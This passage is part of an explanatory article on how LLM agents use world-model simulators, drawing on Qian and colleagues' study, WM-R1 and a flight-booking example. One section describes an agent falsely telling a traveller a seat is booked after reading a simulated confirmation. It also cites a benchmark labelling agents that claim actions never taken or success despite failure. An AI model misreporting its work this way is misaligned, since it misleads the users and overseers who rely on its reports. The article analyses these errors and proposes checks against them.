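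Better prompts fix only part of this. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants in India and Kenya, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for participants in India and increased it by 8.6 for those in Kenya.

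### Predicting whether a customer will accept a booking

A booking agent might use a simulated customer to decide whether to ask the real customer before paying. If a wrong booking is ten times as bad as an extra question, then by the same rule as for DyMo's threshold, the agent should book without asking only when the customer is more than 90% likely to accept the flight.

If the simulated customer accepts the 09:25 in 95 out of 100 simulations, the agent books it without asking. If only 75 out of 100 real customers would have accepted it, the agent makes 25 wrong bookings per 100 customers. Those bookings do as much harm as 250 questions, while asking every customer would have taken only 100 questions.

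Neither study measured how often people accept a particular offer, so the real gap could be smaller or larger. But a simulated customer that rarely pushes back is likely to accept too often. Lowering every prediction by the same amount wouldn't fix this, because the errors differ between groups of people.

The agent can avoid most of this risk by asking the real customer. Like a search, a question does not change the airline's records, so there is little need to simulate the answer. A simulated customer is more useful for choosing which flight to offer first, since a wrong guess then requires only another message. Before paying, the agent should still ask for confirmation, as it does with the SABER safeguard.

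## When the simulator is exact and the agent still does not benefit

Most of the failures described so far began with a wrong prediction, such as an invented flight, a missing record or a customer who agrees too easily. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed that cause by letting agents try actions in an exact copy of the environment. Most agents still did worse with the copy than without it.

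The tasks are visual games, navigation and robot manipulation rather than bookings. In FrozenLake the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push boxes onto targets. In Navigation it must find its way to an object in an indoor scene, and in PrimitiveSkill it must move blocks with a robot arm. The agent sees each state as an image. Like bookings, the games include some final moves, such as falling into a hole in FrozenLake, which ends the attempt.

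### Simulating and acting in one history

On each turn the agent chooses up to three actions and decides whether to run them in the real environment or in the copy. The copy returns up to three images of what would happen, and the real environment stays as it was. Qian and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No simulator.** The agent doesn't know that the copy exists.
- **Optional.** The prompt explains the copy, gives an example of its use and leaves the choice to the agent.
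- **Compulsory.** The prompt tells the agent to simulate its actions every time before it executes them.

Real and simulated results go into the same history *T*. After a simulation the program adds the action and the predicted state, and after a real action it adds the action and the real state:

*T ← T + (a, predicted state)* or *T ← T + (a, real state)*

The published algorithm also records which of the two environments the action ran in.

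No learned world model could predict better than this simulator. For the traveller's agent, the equivalent would be a private copy of the airline's whole system, including every fare and free seat. But the agents weren't told how accurate the simulator was. The prompts describe its output as "predictive, not authoritative", so an agent that gave it little weight was partly following instructions.

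### Results for nine models

The table gives success rates in per cent over all four tasks. The last column is the share of attempts in which the agent simulated at least once when it had the choice.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Compulsory | Attempts with a simulation, optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
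| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 99.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

With the optional simulator, six models got worse, one stayed the same and only the two GPT-5 models improved. Llama-4-Maverick, which simulated in nearly every attempt, lost eight points, although the paper's summary gives the loss as up to 5%.

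The GPT-5 exception is weak evidence that stronger models can use a simulator. The reported percentages are consistent with 684 tasks per model, so GPT-5 solved about six more tasks with the simulator and GPT-5-mini about 14 more, which could easily be chance. GPT-5's best result was on FrozenLake, where it solved about 49 of 64 tasks without the simulator, 57 when it could choose to use it and 58 when it had to. This was the only case, across all models and tasks, where requiring simulation raised the success rate. GPT-5 is the newest of the nine models tested, and the study didn't include Claude or Gemini.

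The summary also says that some agents simulate less than 1% of the time. That figure comes from a separate test on questions about images, where the video generator Wan2.1 served as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than a point. In the interactive tasks, even the model that simulated least did so in 7% of attempts.

### Changes that the simulator didn't cause

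Qian and colleagues also compared results on the same tasks with and without the optional simulator. Across all nine models, about 11% of attempts went from failure to success when the simulator was available, and about 14% went from success to failure. They label these as cases where the world model helped or hurt.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B simulated in only one of its 300 Navigation attempts, yet 93 of the 300 had a different outcome from the baseline. Something other than simulation must have changed at least 92 of them, perhaps the longer prompt or small random differences between runs. A fairer baseline would use the same long prompt with the simulator switched off.

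Llama-4-Maverick solved about 55 fewer tasks overall when it had access to the simulator, too many to attribute to chance. But part of the smaller losses may come from describing the simulator to the agent rather than from the agent using it.

### Three kinds of mistake, in terms of the flight

To find out what went wrong, the team read 60 cases in which the outcome had changed and identified eight reasons for success and eight for failure. GPT-4o then labelled the rest. Its label for the main reason matched the human label in 49 of the 60 cases, although these were the same cases the team had used to create the categories. The failures fall into three groups.

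An agent can ask for the wrong simulation. It may simulate a step whose result is obvious and skip the one that matters, or describe the step too vaguely. In the flight example, the agent might simulate `search_flights`, which it could simply run, and then book the flight without simulating the booking. Or it might simulate the booking but forget to include the bag the traveller asked for, so the simulator returns an exact price that leaves out the bag.

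Qian and colleagues found that agents often use a simulation to confirm a single guess. They recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing the results. An agent that picks the 07:10 flight and simulates only that booking will not find out that the 09:25 is cheaper once the airline adds its fees.

An agent can also misread a correct result. The copy of the airline's system returns "Booking confirmed, $315 charged". The agent notices "confirmed", misses that the total is above the $300 limit, and buys the seat. Unlike the prediction in the first flight example, this one included the booking fee.

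In the last group, agents read the result correctly but don't act on it. This was the main problem in the interactive tasks, where agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. A booking agent might learn that the 09:25 flight costs $290 and meets every condition, then keep simulating it until the real fare has risen to $310. Or it might book the 07:10 because it preferred that flight from the start.

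On the study's project page, Qian and colleagues also describe the reverse error, in which an agent keeps following a simulated path after real observations contradict it. The traveller's agent would make this error if it saw the new $310 fare but booked anyway because the simulation had shown $290.

Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated simulation as a sign of unresolved confusion. That is plausible, but harder tasks probably lead to both more simulations and more failures, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra simulations caused the failures.

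### Mistaking a simulated booking for a real one

When simulated and real calls share a history, a booking agent can make the especially harmful mistake of treating a simulated booking as real. Suppose the agent simulates `book_flight` for the 09:25 and the history records "Booking confirmed, $290 charged". Several turns later, the agent sees the confirmation, concludes that it has finished and tells the traveller that the seat is booked, although the airline has no such booking.

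The prompts for compulsory simulation warn against this kind of confusion by repeating that a simulation executes nothing and that the agent must still give its real actions. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use business software, has separate labels for an agent that claims to have taken an action missing from its record and for one that claims success despite evidence of failure. So agents can make false claims without a simulator, and simulated confirmations in the history would give them another reason to.

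If the agent makes the opposite mistake and takes a real confirmation for a simulated one, it sends the call again and the traveller immediately pays for a second seat.

Better labels would help, but a developer doesn't have to rely on the agent reading them. The program that sends calls can record which ones were real and block a second identical booking. It can also look up the reservation in the airline's system before the agent reports success.

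### Compulsory simulation used up the turns

All nine models did worse when they were forced to simulate than when they had no simulator, and Qian and colleagues conclude that forcing agents to simulate is not effective. However, each attempt was limited to 15 turns, and in the published algorithm a simulation uses up a turn just as a real action does. Subtracting the average number of simulations from the average number of turns, both taken over the nine models, shows how few turns were left for real actions.

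| Task | Real turns, no simulator | Real turns, compulsory | Success, no simulator | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 3.8 | 3.5 | 60% | 50% |
| Navigation | 10.8 | 3.9 | 43% | 24% |
| PrimitiveSkill | 5.8 | 5.1 | 32% | 16% |
| Sokoban | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2% | 1% |

In Navigation, the agents had barely a third of their usual real turns, which helps explain why fewer of them reached their destination. GPT-4o-mini spent 13.9 of its 14.7 turns there on simulations. Qian and colleagues report no meaningful difference in the number of steps between conditions, but the average attempt grew from 8.6 turns without a simulator to 12.7 when simulation was compulsory.

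In PrimitiveSkill, the agents took nearly as many real turns as before but succeeded half as often, so the turn limit can't be the whole explanation. Simulating first somehow made their actions worse, or at least kept them from finishing.

### Would a fixed procedure do better?

One reply to these results is that the agent shouldn't decide when to simulate. A fixed procedure such as WebDreamer's simulates and ranks every candidate action, so the agent can't skip simulation. The agent also can't keep simulating without acting, because each round ends with a real action.

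The poor results for compulsory simulation don't refute this, because the instruction removed only the choice of whether to simulate. The agent still chose what to simulate and how often, read the images itself and decided when to stop. It also didn't have to compare two candidates.

*WM-R1* (Han and Qian, 2026; Tianwen Qian, not the Cheng Qian who led the study above) tested a fixed procedure of proposing, simulating and selecting actions on phone apps. Its simulator, Code2World, writes the next screen as web page code. Although Code2World makes mistakes, the procedure raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate from 22.4% to 28.7% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and from 12.3% to 19.6% on GUI-Odyssey, which involves moving between apps. In the compulsory condition, with an exact simulator, the same model had fallen from 20% to 8%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison,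 but the contrast suggests that the procedure around a simulator can matter more than its accuracy.

*Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents* (2026) also reports consistent gains on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The gains come from a loop in which a language model proposes actions, a world model simulates them, and the language model revises its choice.

Misreading can still happen under a fixed procedure, because a scoring function has to classify $315 as too much. GPT-4o made such mistakes in Chae and colleagues' test even when it was given the real next pages.

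*When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that constant simulation for spatial questions about images can waste computing time and sometimes does harm, because the imagined views are redundant or misleading.

### Training an agent to choose when to simulate

Han and Qian's main system, WM-R1, leaves the decision to the agent but trains the agent. The agent can call the simulator while reasoning. In one example, it simulates a tap on a search bar, sees that nothing happens because the tap landed too far right, corrects the position and simulates again before acting.

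The agent learns by GRPO, the method TRUSTEE used, entirely inside the simulator. Each attempt earns

*reward = success + 0.5 × length score + 0.1 × simulation score*

The simulation score compares an attempt's number of simulations with the average for eight attempts at the same task. A successful attempt scores 0.75 if it used half the average, 0.5 if it used the average and 0.1 if it used twice the average. A failed attempt scores −0.55 if it used half the average and −0.1 if it used the average or more. The score therefore favors fewer simulations when an attempt succeeds and more when it fails.

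During training, simulations per attempt fell from about 4.2 to 1.8, while the average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.52. Han and Qian report that the agent stopped simulating routine steps, such as typing or pressing the home button, and kept simulating taps whose effect was unclear. This is better evidence of good judgement than the drop in simulations, because successful agents directly earn a higher reward for simulating less.

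The trained agent, WM-R1, solved 39.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 28.7% for the fixed procedure and 30.8% for UI-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning without a simulator. When trained without the simulation score in its reward, WM-R1 solved 37.2%. Since WM-R1 had both the training and the simulator, these figures don't show how much it gained from choosing when to simulate. Testing it with the simulator switched off would help separate the effects of the training and the simulator.

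The simpler rule suggested by the WebShop results, to simulate only state-changing calls, can be enough for a booking agent. The program can run these simulations outside the agent's history. Suppose a request needs ten lookups and one booking, and the agent is limited to 15 turns. Simulating every call first would take 22 turns, so the agent would never reach the booking, while simulating only the booking would take 12.
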